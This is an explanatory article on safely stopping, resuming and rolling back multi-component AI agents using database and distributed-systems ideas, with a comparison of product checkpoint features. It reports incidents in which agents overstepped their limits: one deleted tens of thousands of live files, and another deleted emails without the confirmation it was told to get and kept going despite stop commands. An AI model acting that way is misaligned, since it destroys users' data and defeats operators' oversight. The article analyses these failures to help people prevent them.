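# Pausing, resuming and rolling back modular software agents without corrupting shared state

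## What a modular agent consists of and what can be corrupted

A software agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions, such as editing files, querying databases, sending mail or making purchases, and then carries them out. Many agents now consist of several parts that run at the same time and that an operator can start or stop separately. One part may draw up a plan while another calls an airline's booking service and a third writes to the customer. These parts work on the same data. When an operator stops one part or returns it to an earlier state, the files, databases and outside services it was using stay as they are or go on changing. This can leave a combination of states that no uninterrupted run would have produced.

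Such interventions are common. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a security study of how agents recover from failures, cites an enterprise survey from the same year in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action and 42% reported lost revenue from agent failures.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. An agent adds a program that calls the model in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools, which are functions the program can run, such as a shell command or a web search. It then sends the prompt to the model. If the model returns a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries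 the model again. If the output contains no tool call, it is the final answer and the loop ends.

The agent software documentation from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of a request to fix failing tests. On the first turn, the agent runs the test suite and three tests fail. On the next turn it reads two files, then it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which pass. On the last turn it reports the fix in one sentence. The edit to the file remains on disk whether or not the conversation is kept.

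The model retains nothing from one call to the next, so Codex sends the whole conversation again each time. Every model has a context window, which is the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call. When a conversation gets close to that limit, the program replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in this step. Some details of what the agent has done will presumably be lost too, such as the fact that a ticket it bought was non-refundable.

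### Components and the runtime

Larger systems put several such loops under one runtime, the software that runs the parts, passes on their tool calls and saves their progress. A component is any part that an operator can start and stop separately. It may be a planning agent, a sub-agent that runs its own loop on a piece of the task, or a tool server, a program that offers tools to agents over a shared interface. Components often have access to only part of each other's work. In Anthropic's software, for example, a sub-agent returns only its final response to the agent that launched it, not the intermediate steps.

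Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering account from April 2026, describes how the company first put all the parts of its agent into one container, a closed-off environment on a server. If the container failed, the whole session was lost. Its engineers then split the agent into a log of everything that had happened, a loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls, and a sandbox in which the agent runs code and edits files. Each part can now fail or be replaced without taking the others down, which also means that one part can be newer than another.

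The running example is a small travel agent with three components: a planner that picks a flight and a hotel, a booker that buys them, and a notifier that writes to the traveller. All three read and write one trip record, which includes a budget of 1,500 euros. The booker orders a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel to save time. Each price fits the budget on its own and both calls succeed, but the trip now costs 1,600 euros. The figures come from *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026), in which a single agent makes both bookings.

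Running the two purchases in sequence would not have prevented the overspending. Anthropic's software runs tools that change something one after another, and reserves parallel execution for tools that only read. But if one model output contains both orders, the model has decided to buy the hotel before learning the result of the flight purchase, and sequential calls still spend 1,600 euros. Some component has to add up the prices between the first purchase and the second.

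### Four places where state lives

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) observes that an agent's state is spread across its conversation, model outputs, tool responses, files, databases and external services. For stopping and restarting, it is enough to distinguish four places where state is kept.

One is the component's own context and memory, which consist of the conversation so far and any notes it keeps for later sessions. The booker's context contains the planner's instructions and the airline's replies.

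The runtime keeps a separate record of progress, which lists the steps that have finished, what they returned and which steps are still pending. Anthropic stresses that its session log is distinct from the model's context window, since the log keeps events that compaction has removed from the context. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting state, would add permissions, credentials and lists of open commitments, which also outlive a conversation and determine what the agent may do next.

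The workspace holds files, local databases and running processes. The trip record in the example is a file in the workspace. It is shared state, meaning data that more than one component, or someone outside the system, reads or writes.

Finally, the agent uses outside services, here the airline, the hotel and the mail provider. Their state belongs to other people and can change without the agent's involvement, as when a fare goes up. Wu and colleagues assume in their model of recovery that rolling back the agent does not roll back this state.

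A single purchase changes all four, but at different times. The airline issues the ticket. The runtime logs the reply, which then enters the booker's context. On a later turn, the booker writes the confirmation number into the trip record. If the booker's machine fails just after the airline issues the ticket, the ticket exists but isn't recorded in the other three places. If the machine fails somewhat later, the ticket may be in the runtime's log but not in the trip record. Most of what can go wrong with pausing and rolling back comes from mismatches like these.

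### Starting, pausing, resuming, restarting, rolling back

Products use "pause", "resume" and "roll back" loosely, so these terms need fixed meanings, but two other definitions come first. A checkpoint is a saved copy of part of the system's state from which a run can continue. Its recovery boundary is the set of things it restores.

| Operation | What the runtime does | Where the component continues |
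|---|---|---|
| Start | Creates the component with its instructions, tools and task, and makes the first model call | At the beginning |
| Pause | Makes no new model or tool calls for the component, and keeps its state | Nowhere, until someone resumes it |
| Resume | Takes up the calls again from the state it kept | After the last recorded step |
| Restart | Ends the component's process, if it is still running, and creates a new one | After the last recorded step if the record survived, otherwise at the beginning |
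| Roll back | Returns everything inside the recovery boundary to an earlier checkpoint | At that checkpoint |

None of the five operations acts on the outside services. Pausing the booker does not recall an order already on its way to the airline, and rolling the booker back does not return the ticket.

Resuming continues from the newest available state, whereas rolling back deliberately returns to an older one and discards the progress made since. Whether a restart leads to either depends on what survived the old process. In Anthropic's design, the log is stored outside the loop, so after a crash a new copy of the loop can fetch the log and resume from the last event. In the earlier single-container design, the same crash would have sent the agent back to the beginning without undoing any purchases it had already made.

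Real systems deviate from the table. The rollback command of Hermes, a general-purpose agent that Wu and colleagues examined, restores files but removes only the most recent turn of the conversation. E2B, a service that rents out sandboxes, restores a snapshot by creating a new sandbox from it, and the old one may still be running. That is closer to a fork, a second run that begins from a saved state while the original continues. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes an experimental runtime, treats forking as the more delicate case. A fork gets new process identities, drops the model actions that were pending at the checkpoint, and loses any permission that has expired or been revoked since. If the pending actions were kept, two copies of the booker could both place the same order.

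### Corruption as a broken invariant

In the travel example, every file is intact and the airline and the hotel both did what the booker asked, but the shared state is corrupt because it violates an invariant, a condition it must always satisfy. Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues (1995), in *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels*, a standard work on databases, treat the invariant as a formula over the whole database that is either true or false. For the trip, the formula includes the condition that bookings never exceed the budget. It is false here because the bookings of 900 and 700 total 1,600, and the budget is 1,500.

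An invariant can be broken briefly during an operation, but it must hold whenever anyone outside the operation can read the data and whenever the operation ends, however it ends. Berenson and colleagues give the example of a bank moving 40 dollars between two accounts that hold 50 each. After the withdrawal and before the deposit, the accounts hold 10 and 50, so the total is 60 instead of 100. Any program that makes the two changes one after the other passes through such a state. It causes harm if someone else reads the accounts at that moment or the program stops there.

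The same paper gives an example similar to the broken budget. A rule limits a set of tasks to eight hours in total. Two programs each find seven hours on the list and add a one-hour task. Each addition is valid given what the program read, but together they bring the total to nine hours. A database that checks only for two writers changing the same entry finds no conflict, because the programs added different entries. The flight and the hotel are a harder case still, because two different companies hold their records.

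Repairing one invariant can break another. Trofimov and Novikov let their agent abandon the trip and cancel the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so that purchase remains. Spending is back to 900 euros, which is within budget. If the traveller also required either a complete trip or no purchase at all, that condition is now false, and no further cancellation can fix it. An operator can't tell whether a rollback was safe without knowing which conditions were supposed to hold, and for many agents nobody has written them down.

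Corruption commonly takes one of four forms.

A duplicated effect usually begins with a lost reply. The booker orders the flight and the airline issues the ticket, but the confirmation never arrives. In ACM Queue in 2012, Pat Helland called the time between sending a request and receiving an answer "the point of confusion", when the work may be done, may be done soon, or may never be done. A caller that cannot tell whether its request took effect has an unknown outcome. If the booker orders again and the first order had gone through, the traveller has two tickets, for 1,800 euros.

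If the runtime instead assumes success when a confirmation fails to arrive, it can produce a missing effect, where the trip record lists a flight that the airline never booked. Trofimov and Novikov, who include both patterns in a catalogue of eight, distinguish this from bad planning. The agent remembered the flight but finished the job relying on a purchase that had not happened.

A newer value can be overwritten even when no message is lost. In the textbook example from Berenson and colleagues, two programs read the value 100. One adds 20 and writes 120. The other adds 30 to the 100 it read and writes 130. Both report success, but the first program's 20 is lost. Agents are especially prone to this because a model call, which can take many seconds, comes between the read and the write. Suppose the planner reads the trip record and spends half a minute composing a new itinerary, while the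 booker enters the flight's confirmation number. When the planner writes the whole record back, it erases the number. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, reproduced a lost update of this type in deer-flow, an agent system from ByteDance, and the loss produced no error message.

A record can also refer to something that no longer exists. If the notifier emails the traveller the hotel's address and the booker then cancels the hotel to get back under budget, the trip record may still contain the reservation number, and the email will still contain the address. A database can require every reference to point to an existing entry, but only for entries within that database. No such rule connects a file in the agent's workspace to a hotel's reservation system or to a message in someone's inbox.

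### Idempotent operations, logs and transactions

Database engineers met these problems long before there were language models, and three of their ideas recur in almost every proposed remedy.

An operation is idempotent if carrying it out several times has the same effect as carrying it out once. In examples from ACM Queue, sweeping a floor is idempotent and withdrawing a billion dollars is not, but processing withdrawal number XYZ "if not already processed" is. Numbering an order in the same way makes it safe to repeat after a lost reply, provided that the airline checks the number.

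A log is an append-only list of changes, stored where a crash is unlikely to destroy it. If each entry holds both the old value and the new one, the software can undo a change by writing back the old value or redo it by writing the new one. Undoing a change this way does not reverse its effects outside the stored data. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) illustrates this with Theseus, who followed Ariadne's string back out of the Labyrinth but did not revive the Minotaur by doing so.

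A transaction is a group of actions that takes the data from one state that satisfies the invariants to another. Either all of the actions take effect or none do. A transaction ends in a commit, which makes its changes final and visible, or in an abort, which removes them. The bank transfer is safe as a transaction because nobody else can read the accounts while the total is 60.

Gray also tried the idea on a human travel agent and reported that it "crumbles". The airline and the hotel each run and commit their own transaction. After that, the travel agent cannot abort either one and can only compensate with a new action that offsets the earlier one, such as a cancellation. Forty-five years later, Sun and colleagues define a transaction for software agents. Its effects become visible only after the required checks succeed. Otherwise, the system rolls back or compensates the "recoverable effects",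 which do not include a non-refundable flight.

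## Stopping: when a component can be halted without leaving work half done

An operator who pauses the booker usually doesn't know what it is doing at that moment. If the pause comes after the booker buys the ticket but before it updates the trip record, it leaves the same mismatch as a crash at that point. A pause a minute earlier or later might be harmless.

A component is at a safe stopping point when an operator can halt it permanently without leaving an invariant broken or losing the only record of something it has done. The task need not be finished. A planner that has compared three of ten flights can stop there, because nobody else relies on the comparison yet. Even a pause meant to be temporary has to meet this standard, because many pauses become permanent, for instance when the operator abandons the task.

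### Quiescence and tranquillity

A runtime can rarely check this definition directly, because it doesn't know the invariants. It can often see which components are still working with each other, and the best-known test uses only that. In *The Evolving Philosophers Problem* (1990), Jeff Kramer and Jeff Magee asked when an operator can change one part of a distributed program while the rest keeps running. They use "transaction" more loosely than database engineers do, for an exchange between components that carries out a task and ends within a bounded time. A component is quiescent if it meets four conditions:

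- It has no transaction under way that it started itself.
- It will not start any new ones.
- It is not serving a transaction that another component started.
- No other component has started, or will start, a transaction that still needs it.

To make the booker quiescent, a runtime must order it and every component that might call on it, directly or through others, to start nothing new, and then wait for their work to finish. Giving the order to the booker alone is not enough, because other components may still need it. All of them must keep answering requests in the meantime, or the work already under way could never finish.

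In 2007, Yves Vandewoude and colleagues proposed a weaker condition, which they called tranquillity. The component must still have no transaction of its own under way, start no new ones and be processing no request. But other components may be running transactions that involve it, as long as none of these has already used it and might use it again. The component can therefore be stopped before a transaction first uses it or after the transaction has finished with it.

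Suppose the planner sends the booker two orders, first for the flight and then for the hotel, and treats the whole trip as one transaction.

| Moment in the trip | Booker has no tool call running | Tranquil | Quiescent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner is comparing flights and has not contacted the booker | Yes | Yes | No |
| The booker has ordered the flight and the airline has not replied | No | No | No |
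| The airline has confirmed, but the trip record lacks the number | Yes | No | No |
| The trip record lists the flight, and the hotel order is still to come | Yes | No | No |
| The trip record lists both bookings, and the notifier is writing to the traveller | Yes | Yes | No |
| The trip is over and the planner may not begin another | Yes | Yes | Yes |

After the airline confirms, the booker makes a model call before it records the number. No tool is running during that call, so a runtime that checks only for running tools would classify the booker as idle and could stop it with the flight booked but not recorded. Quiescence and tranquillity both rule this out. They also rule out a stop between recording the flight and ordering the hotel, which would be harmless if the budget were the only invariant but is correctly ruled out if the traveller wants a complete trip or none.

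Some caution of this kind is unavoidable. Baresi, Ghezzi and colleagues proved in *Efficient Dynamic Updates of Distributed Components Through Version Consistency* (2017) that no program can decide for every update whether a given moment is safe, even if the component is idle. Their proof constructs an update that is correct only if an arbitrary program eventually halts, which no general method can determine.

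They also measured how long replacing a component delayed requests in a travel-booking application that normally answered in about 2.9 seconds. Using quiescence delayed the affected requests by up to 3 seconds. Their own criterion, which requires each transaction to run entirely on either the old version or the new one, kept the delay below half a second when both versions could run side by side. When the software waited for a suitable moment to replace a heavily used component, no such moment came within 30 seconds.

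Tranquillity is quicker, but it can be unsafe. In an example from the same paper, a web portal obtains a security token from a login component and passes it to a processing component, which sends it to the login component for verification. Between these two requests the login component is tranquil, since it has finished serving the portal and the processing component has not yet contacted it. If an operator replaces it at that point with a version that uses different encryption, the verification fails. Vandewoude and colleagues had assumed that requests passed on in this way are independent of the original one. In the travel application, tranquillity failed to guarantee a consistent update in about 5–10% of cases. A pause that changes nothing would not cause this failure, but agents often resume with new instructions or a newer model.

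Agents make both conditions harder to use. A component is sure to reach quiescence eventually only if every transaction ends, and a trip may wait two days for the traveller's approval. Hayden, Saur and colleagues mention a similar worry about ordinary software in *A Study of Dynamic Software Update Quiescence for Multithreaded Programs*, that waiting for every thread to reach a safe point could delay an update indefinitely. Baresi and colleagues analyse a program's compiled code to determine when a transaction has finished with a component, but no such analysis can predict what a model will do next. If the planner might use the booker again at any time, the booker is tranquil only before its first order and after the end of the trip, so tranquillity loses much of its advantage over quiescence.

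### The case for simply crashing

In *Crash-Only Software*, Candea and Fox (2003) argued that an operator should be able to stop a component at any moment. Nobody can build a system that never crashes, so software must be at least as well prepared for a crash as for an orderly shutdown. The orderly shutdown is then redundant, and it adds a second way of stopping that has its own code and bugs. They proposed that components stop only by crashing and start only by running their recovery procedure.

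If a component is always stopped by crashing it, its recovery code runs at every start and so gets far more testing than code that runs only in emergencies. The off switch is outside the component, so it works even when the component hangs or misbehaves. The Unix command `kill -9`, for example, ends a process without running any of its code. Crashing can also be faster. In what Candea and Fox call a casual comparison, Windows XP took 61 seconds to shut down cleanly and restart, but 48 seconds to come back from a crash.

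Agents crash, just as web servers do, so they need to be able to recover, but recovery isn't always possible. Candea and Fox make it possible by keeping all important data in dedicated stores that survive crashes, setting a time limit on every call, and marking whether each request is idempotent (safe to repeat). After a crash, the caller repeats the idempotent requests. For the rest, the system can roll back, compensate, or tolerate the resulting inconsistency. An operator can move the trip record into a store of this kind, but doesn't control how the airline keeps its data or whether it recognises a repeated order. If the ticket is also non-refundable, the operator can only tolerate the inconsistency.

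Candea and Fox restricted their proposal to systems inside one data centre and under one administration, with many short tasks, and required most requests to be idempotent. A component that buys flights from an airline falls outside these limits because the airline is under separate administration and the purchase requests can't be made idempotent without its help.

Orderly shutdown is therefore useful for the booker, because it can lead to a different state after recovery than a crash would. If the booker crashes while an order is in flight, someone has to find out later whether it went through. Waiting two more seconds for the reply before stopping gives the booker a confirmation number instead. The machine may still fail during those two seconds, so recovery is also necessary, but orderly shutdown reduces the number of cases it has to handle.

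### Microreboots and supervisors

A year later, in *Microreboot*, Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues tested the crash-only approach on an auction site modelled on eBay, with 500 simulated users. They injected three faults, ten minutes apart, in each of two runs. In one run, the recovery software restarted the whole server process after each fault. Each restart took about 19 seconds, during which the site served nobody, and an average of 3,917 requests failed. In the other run, the software restarted only the faulty component or a small group around it, which the paper calls a microreboot. Each microreboot took 0.4 to 0.8 seconds, most of the site's functions stayed available, and an average of 78 requests failed.

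The paper also contains evidence that waiting briefly before stopping a component reduces failed requests. Rebooting four components, one at a time, caused 94 failed requests in total. When the server told users' browsers to try again two seconds later, 48 failed. When it also waited 200 milliseconds before each reboot so that requests already being processed could finish, 9 failed.

These losses were low because the auction site kept its persistent data in a database, which rolled back any transaction that a reboot interrupted. If components share data in memory and one reboots during an update, the others continue with inconsistent data, which a full restart would have cleared. Candea and colleagues also constructed a case in which a component opens a database connection that the server doesn't track, takes a lock and shares the connection with a second component. After the first component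 reboots, the lock remains until the database session times out. Coding agents can easily have the same problem, because any shell command may start a background process that the runtime doesn't track.

Components that refer to one another have to restart together, and on the auction site five of them formed such a group. Erlang, a language that Ericsson built for telephone systems, lets programmers state these groups explicitly. An Erlang program can restart one module without restarting the rest, as Wikipedia's *Crash-only software* notes. A process called a supervisor does this. It starts other processes, watches them and restarts them when they fail, and since some of these may be supervisors too, the program forms a tree. The programmer gives each supervisor a strategy:

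- `one_for_one` restarts only the process that failed.
- `rest_for_one` restarts the failed process and those that the supervisor started after it.
- `one_for_all` restarts all of the supervisor's processes.

Suppose a supervisor starts the planner, the booker and the notifier in that order, and the booker crashes while the notifier is composing a message about the hotel. Under `one_for_one`, only the booker restarts, so the notifier sends the message, although the new booker may have no record of the reservation. Under `rest_for_one`, the notifier restarts too and drops the message, while the planner keeps its itinerary. Under `one_for_all`, the planner also restarts and may pick a different flight after the booker has already paid for one.

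An Erlang supervisor also limits how often it restarts processes, by default to once in five seconds. If that limit is exceeded, it ends all its processes and itself, and leaves the problem to the supervisor above it. If a booking component orders a flight each time it starts, this also limits how many tickets it orders. When a supervisor shuts down an ordinary process, it first sends it a request to exit and by default waits up to five seconds before killing it.

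### How agent runtimes stop a component

Agent runtimes stop components in much the same ways, separately or in combination.

| Method | Calls in flight | Child processes |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative cancel request | May stop, finish or ignore the request | End only if the component ends them |
| Interrupt between steps | Finish, and the runtime logs the result | Background processes keep running |
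| Killing the process | Lose their caller, but may still take effect | Often keep running, unless the kill covers the whole group or container |

In a cooperative stop, the runtime sends a component a request to stop, and the component stops when it next checks for such requests. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tool servers, defines a request of this kind. A server that receives it should stop the work, but may ignore the request if the work is already complete or cannot be cancelled. The server may also send its reply before the request arrives. A runtime that treats cancelled work as never done may therefore miss an action that was completed, such as a purchase.

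When the runtime interrupts an agent between steps, it lets the current tool call finish and then makes no further model call. It keeps the tool's reply, which avoids most cases where the outcome is unknown. But it can halt the booker after the airline confirms the booking and before the booker enters the confirmation number in the trip record, leaving the number only in the runtime's log. A simple remedy is to have the booking tool write the number to the trip record before it returns. This shortens the gap from the length of a model call to a few milliseconds, so the end of the step becomes a much better place to stop.

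Killing a process needs no cooperation from it and takes effect at once. On Unix-like systems, this doesn't normally kill the processes it started, so a script can keep running after the agent that launched it is killed. Ending the main process of a container ends everything inside the container, but nothing outside it. Docker, a program for running containers, normally sends a stop request first, then kills the process if it is still running after ten seconds. An agent waiting twelve seconds for an airline's confirmation could therefore be killed before the confirmation arrives.

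*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six ways to intervene in a running agent: pause it, escalate to a person, narrow its permissions, modify the arguments of a call, defer an action until some condition holds, or roll back. A policy engine can apply them at seven points, from forming a plan to writing the audit record. Narrowing permissions looks the most useful for reaching a safe stopping point. A runtime could withdraw the booker's permission to buy but still let it record what it has already bought, which resembles Kramer and Magee's order to start nothing new but finish what is under way. Tallam's prototype decides in under ten microseconds, but it has not yet been benchmarked with live agents. Even a fast decision made between steps does not affect a tool call that is already running.

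### Stopping in time

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The account is the developer's own, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* took it from a Reddit post that has since disappeared. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had asked the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone, but the test environment contained 614 Windows folders that were links to the originals. When the agent cleared out the environment, the deletion followed those links. It removed about 55,550 files, when only some 7,300 should have been deleted, along with the stored file contents that Git, the project's version-control system, would have needed to restore the rest. Ten earlier tasks in the same series had gone without trouble.

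The agent deleted an average of 468 live files per second. At that rate, a person who takes 20 seconds to notice and react loses more than 9,000 files, and one who takes five seconds loses over 2,300.

The method of stopping would also have mattered. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, on the French site Developpez.com, traces the deletion to a cleanup script the agent had written. If the script ran as a single tool call, an interrupt that waits for a gap between steps would have taken effect only after the last file was gone. A cancel request would have helped only if it reached the script or the tool running it, and killing the agent might have left the script running. The operator would have had to kill the script itself or a container holding both the agent and the script. Even then, some files would already have been lost, so the last safe stopping point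 was before the script started. A check at that point, such as a runtime rule requiring a person's approval before any bulk deletion, doesn't depend on how fast anyone reacts.

A case from February 2026 shows that a stop command can fail to reach any component that would act on it. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had connected OpenClaw, a personal agent, to her inbox and told it to confirm before acting. It deleted hundreds of emails anyway, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records Yue's account that the instruction to confirm was lost in compaction and that the agent carried on despite repeated commands to stop. She could not stop it from her phone and had to end it on the Mac mini where it was running. Fortune (2026) also covered the case, but the details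 come from Yue's own posts.

Her commands probably reached the model as more text in the conversation, or waited in a queue for its next turn. In either case the runtime keeps making calls until the model ends its turn, so neither is a stop in the sense used here. A switch outside the component, which Candea and Fox had recommended, did work. A good off switch shouldn't depend on whether the model is willing to be stopped.

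### "A halt in a safe state"

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require that people overseeing high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, can interrupt them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must have a stop button or a similar procedure that allows the system "to come to a halt in a safe state". The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, including hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The travel agent in the example would probably not count as high-risk.

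The Act doesn't define a safe state. Killing every process stops an agent made of several components but may leave payments without records. Waiting for quiescence leaves a safer state, but the halt may come too late to prevent the harm that made someone press the button. A reasonable reading would combine the two. The button acts on the runtime, not the model, and immediately blocks all new side effects except the recording of finished ones. Calls in flight get a fixed time to return, after which the runtime kills all remaining processes, including those started by tools. It then gives the operator a list of calls whose outcomes are unknown. If someone pressed the button just after the booker ordered the flight, and the airline didn't reply in time, that order would be on the list.

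## Checkpoints: what is restored and what is left behind

An operator who stops an agent may not want it to resume from the same point. The planner may have misread the dates, or the booker may have filled the trip record with errors. To go back, the operator needs a checkpoint from before the mistake. If that checkpoint covers several components, their saved states must be consistent with each other.

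### Consistent checkpoints

Suppose the planner controls the 1,500-euro budget and passes money to the booker in messages. The runtime saves the planner's state while the planner still holds all 1,500 euros. The planner then sends the booker 900 euros for the flight, and the runtime saves the booker's state after the money arrives. Both copies are accurate, but together they contain 2,400 euros because the 900 euros appear in both. If an operator restores this checkpoint, the planner can hand out the same 900 euros again. The agent could then spend 2,400 euros without either component exceeding its own balance.

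A checkpoint is consistent if, for every event reflected in its saved states, the cause is reflected too. For messages, Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (2002) that if one component's saved state shows a message as received, the sender's saved state must show it as sent. The checkpoint above breaks this rule because the booker's saved state shows 900 euros as received, but the planner's does not show them as sent.

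The runtime may do the reverse, saving the planner after it sends the money and the booker before the money arrives, because the message is in transit. But the checkpoint must then include the message. Otherwise the restored planner holds 600 euros, the booker holds nothing, and the 900 euros in the message are lost.

Saving every component at the same instant would avoid both errors, but components on different machines don't share an exact clock. The runtime could instead stop them all first, but waiting for quiescence causes delays. In *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), Chandy and Lamport showed how to avoid both errors without a shared clock or stopping the components. They compared the task to several photographers piecing together a picture of a sky full of migrating birds while the birds keep moving.

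### The Chandy–Lamport algorithm

In their algorithm, each component saves its own state and also records the messages that were on their way to it. To separate messages sent before a save from those sent after it, the components use markers, special messages that have no effect on the work itself. There are two rules:

- After saving its state, a component sends a marker to every component it can send messages to, before it sends them anything else.
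- When a marker arrives, a component that has not yet saved its state does so immediately and records that channel as empty. If it has already saved its state, it records the messages that arrived on that channel after the save and before the marker.

Any component can start a checkpoint. In the following run, the planner starts it. The booker already holds 100 of the 1,500 euros, which the planner gave it for a seat reservation.

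| Step | Planner holds | On the way | Booker holds | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The planner saves its state and sends a marker | 1,400 | – | 100 | Planner: 1,400 |
| 2. The planner sends 900 for the flight | 500 | 900 to booker | 100 | – |
| 3. The booker returns the 100, which it doesn't need | 500 | 900 to booker, 100 to planner | 0 | – |
| 4. The planner's marker reaches the booker, which saves its state and sends a marker back | 500 | 900 to booker, 100 to planner | 0 | Booker: 0. Channel from planner: empty |
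| 5. The 900 reaches the booker | 500 | 100 to planner | 900 | – |
| 6. The 100 reaches the planner | 600 | – | 900 | – |
| 7. The booker's marker reaches the planner | 600 | – | 900 | Channel from booker: 100 |

The checkpoint contains 1,400 euros with the planner, none with the booker and 100 on the way back, a total of 1,500. It cannot include the 900 euros twice, because messages on a channel arrive in the order the planner sent them. The marker therefore reaches the booker before the money does, and the booker saves its state before receiving the money.

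The system was never in the saved state, because the planner never held 1,400 euros while 100 were on their way back to it. Chandy and Lamport proved that it could have been, and the example shows how the proof works. The planner sent the 900 euros after its save, and the booker returned the 100 before its own save. Neither event caused the other, so they could have happened in the opposite order, with the system in exactly the saved state between them. The general proof swaps pairs like this one until every event that precedes its component's save comes before every event that follows its component's save. The system could therefore have reached the checkpoint from its state when the algorithm began, and gone on from there to its state when the algorithm ended. An invariant that holds in every reachable state also holds in the checkpoint.

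The algorithm assumes that channels neither lose nor reorder messages and that every component follows the marker rules. An operator can ensure both for the planner, the booker and the notifier. The airline's system will not save its state when a marker arrives, so a checkpoint made this way does not include the airline's bookings.

### The domino effect

If components save their states without coordinating, there may be no consistent set of recent checkpoints at all. Suppose the planner, the booker and the notifier each have a checkpoint from the start of the trip, and then:

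1. The planner orders the flight, and the booker saves its state after receiving the order.
2. The booker tells the notifier that it has bought the flight, and the notifier saves its state.
3. The notifier tells the planner that it has informed the traveller, and the planner saves its state.
4. The booker crashes.

The booker returns to its latest checkpoint, taken before it wrote to the notifier. The notifier's latest checkpoint includes that message, so the notifier has to return to the start, before it wrote to the planner. The planner's latest checkpoint includes the notifier's message, so the planner has to return to the start too. At that point the planner has not ordered a flight, but the booker's checkpoint includes the order, so the booker has to go back further as well, and one crash has made all three agents' latest checkpoints useless.

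Elnozahy and colleagues call this the domino effect, and they call the most recent consistent set of checkpoints the recovery line, which here is the start of the trip. One way to prevent the domino effect is to coordinate the checkpoints, for example with markers. Another is to attach information to ordinary messages so the receiver can determine when it needs to save an extra checkpoint. A third is to log every event whose result the software could not predict, so that a component can repeat its steps exactly from an old checkpoint. For an agent, this log would have to include every model output and tool reply.

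### Output commit

When the three components roll back to the start of the trip, the traveller still has a ticket and an email about it. Elnozahy and colleagues cite a printer, which cannot take back a character it has printed, and a cash machine, which cannot recover money it has dispensed. They treat all such things as one special process that never rolls back and takes no part in recovery.

Before such a system sends a message to the outside world, it must make sure that it can recover the state that produced the message, whatever fails later. This is called the output-commit problem. For example, before the booker orders the flight, the runtime has to save both the decision to order and the planner's decision to allocate the money, so that a later crash can't return the agent to a point before it decided to buy. Inputs may not be available again after a crash, so a common approach is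 to save each one, such as the traveller's approval, before any component acts on it. Saving takes time, which delays every order.

Agent developers can break this rule without noticing. LangGraph, a widely used framework for agent workflows, saves its state between steps. If one step both asks the model which flight to buy and buys it, a workflow that crashes just after the purchase will resume from before the decision and ask the model again, and the model may choose a different flight. Putting the decision and the purchase in separate steps avoids this, but if the workflow resumes just before the purchase, its saved state still will not show whether the airline has received the order.

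### What current products restore

Wu and colleagues sorted twelve systems by recovery boundary. Some restore the runtime's record of progress, others restore files in the workspace, and others restore a whole sandbox, including its running processes. The products' documentation gives more detail.

| System | When it saves | What it can restore | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | After every workflow step | Messages, intermediate results, pending steps | Files, processes, outside services |
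| CrewAI | After every finished task, by default | Task progress, results, agents' memory | Files, processes, outside services |
| Cline | After every tool use | Project files, conversation, or both | Processes, files outside the project, outside services |
| Claude Code | Before every user prompt | Files changed with its editing tools, conversation, or both | Changes by shell commands, most sub-agent edits, processes, outside services |
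| Replit | At milestones in the agent's work | Project files, conversation, settings, and the development database on request | Production database (separate procedure), outside services |
| E2B | When the developer's program asks for it | Files and memory, including running processes | Open connections, everything outside the sandbox |

LangChain's *Use time-travel* warns that LangGraph reruns the steps after the chosen checkpoint, including model calls and requests to outside services, and that the results may differ. By default, a workflow nested inside another counts as a single step. If the booker is a nested workflow that buys the flight and then the hotel, an operator cannot return to the point between the two purchases.

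In CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, automatic saves are "best-effort". If a save fails, CrewAI logs the failure and continues the run, so the newest checkpoint after a crash may be older than the operator expects.

Cline, a coding agent, keeps copies of the project files in a hidden Git repository. The company's promise in *Checkpoints* that "The cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero" is fair for a mistake in a project file but not for a purchase, which restoring files can't undo. Cline can also restore files while keeping the conversation, so the agent can still see why its first attempt failed. But the conversation then describes edits that no longer exist, and the agent may rely on them.

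Anthropic documents several gaps in Claude Code's checkpoints. A rewind does not undo changes made by shell commands, and it usually misses edits by sub-agents and by people working in other programs. It also skips files that are links, and shows a warning. In the September case, a cleanup script deleted the 48,218 files, so a rewind would probably not have restored them. According to Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, the version for developers who build their own agents tracks only changes made through three editing tools, and it leaves the conversation as it is.

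Replit, a service for building and hosting apps, includes the database in its checkpoints, but a rollback leaves the database unchanged by default. Restoring the development database is an extra option, and the production database, which real users depend on, has a separate restore procedure. If the agent renamed a database column after the checkpoint and only the program is rolled back, the program will use the old name and fail. Restoring the database as well would fix that, but would also discard whatever people had entered since the checkpoint.

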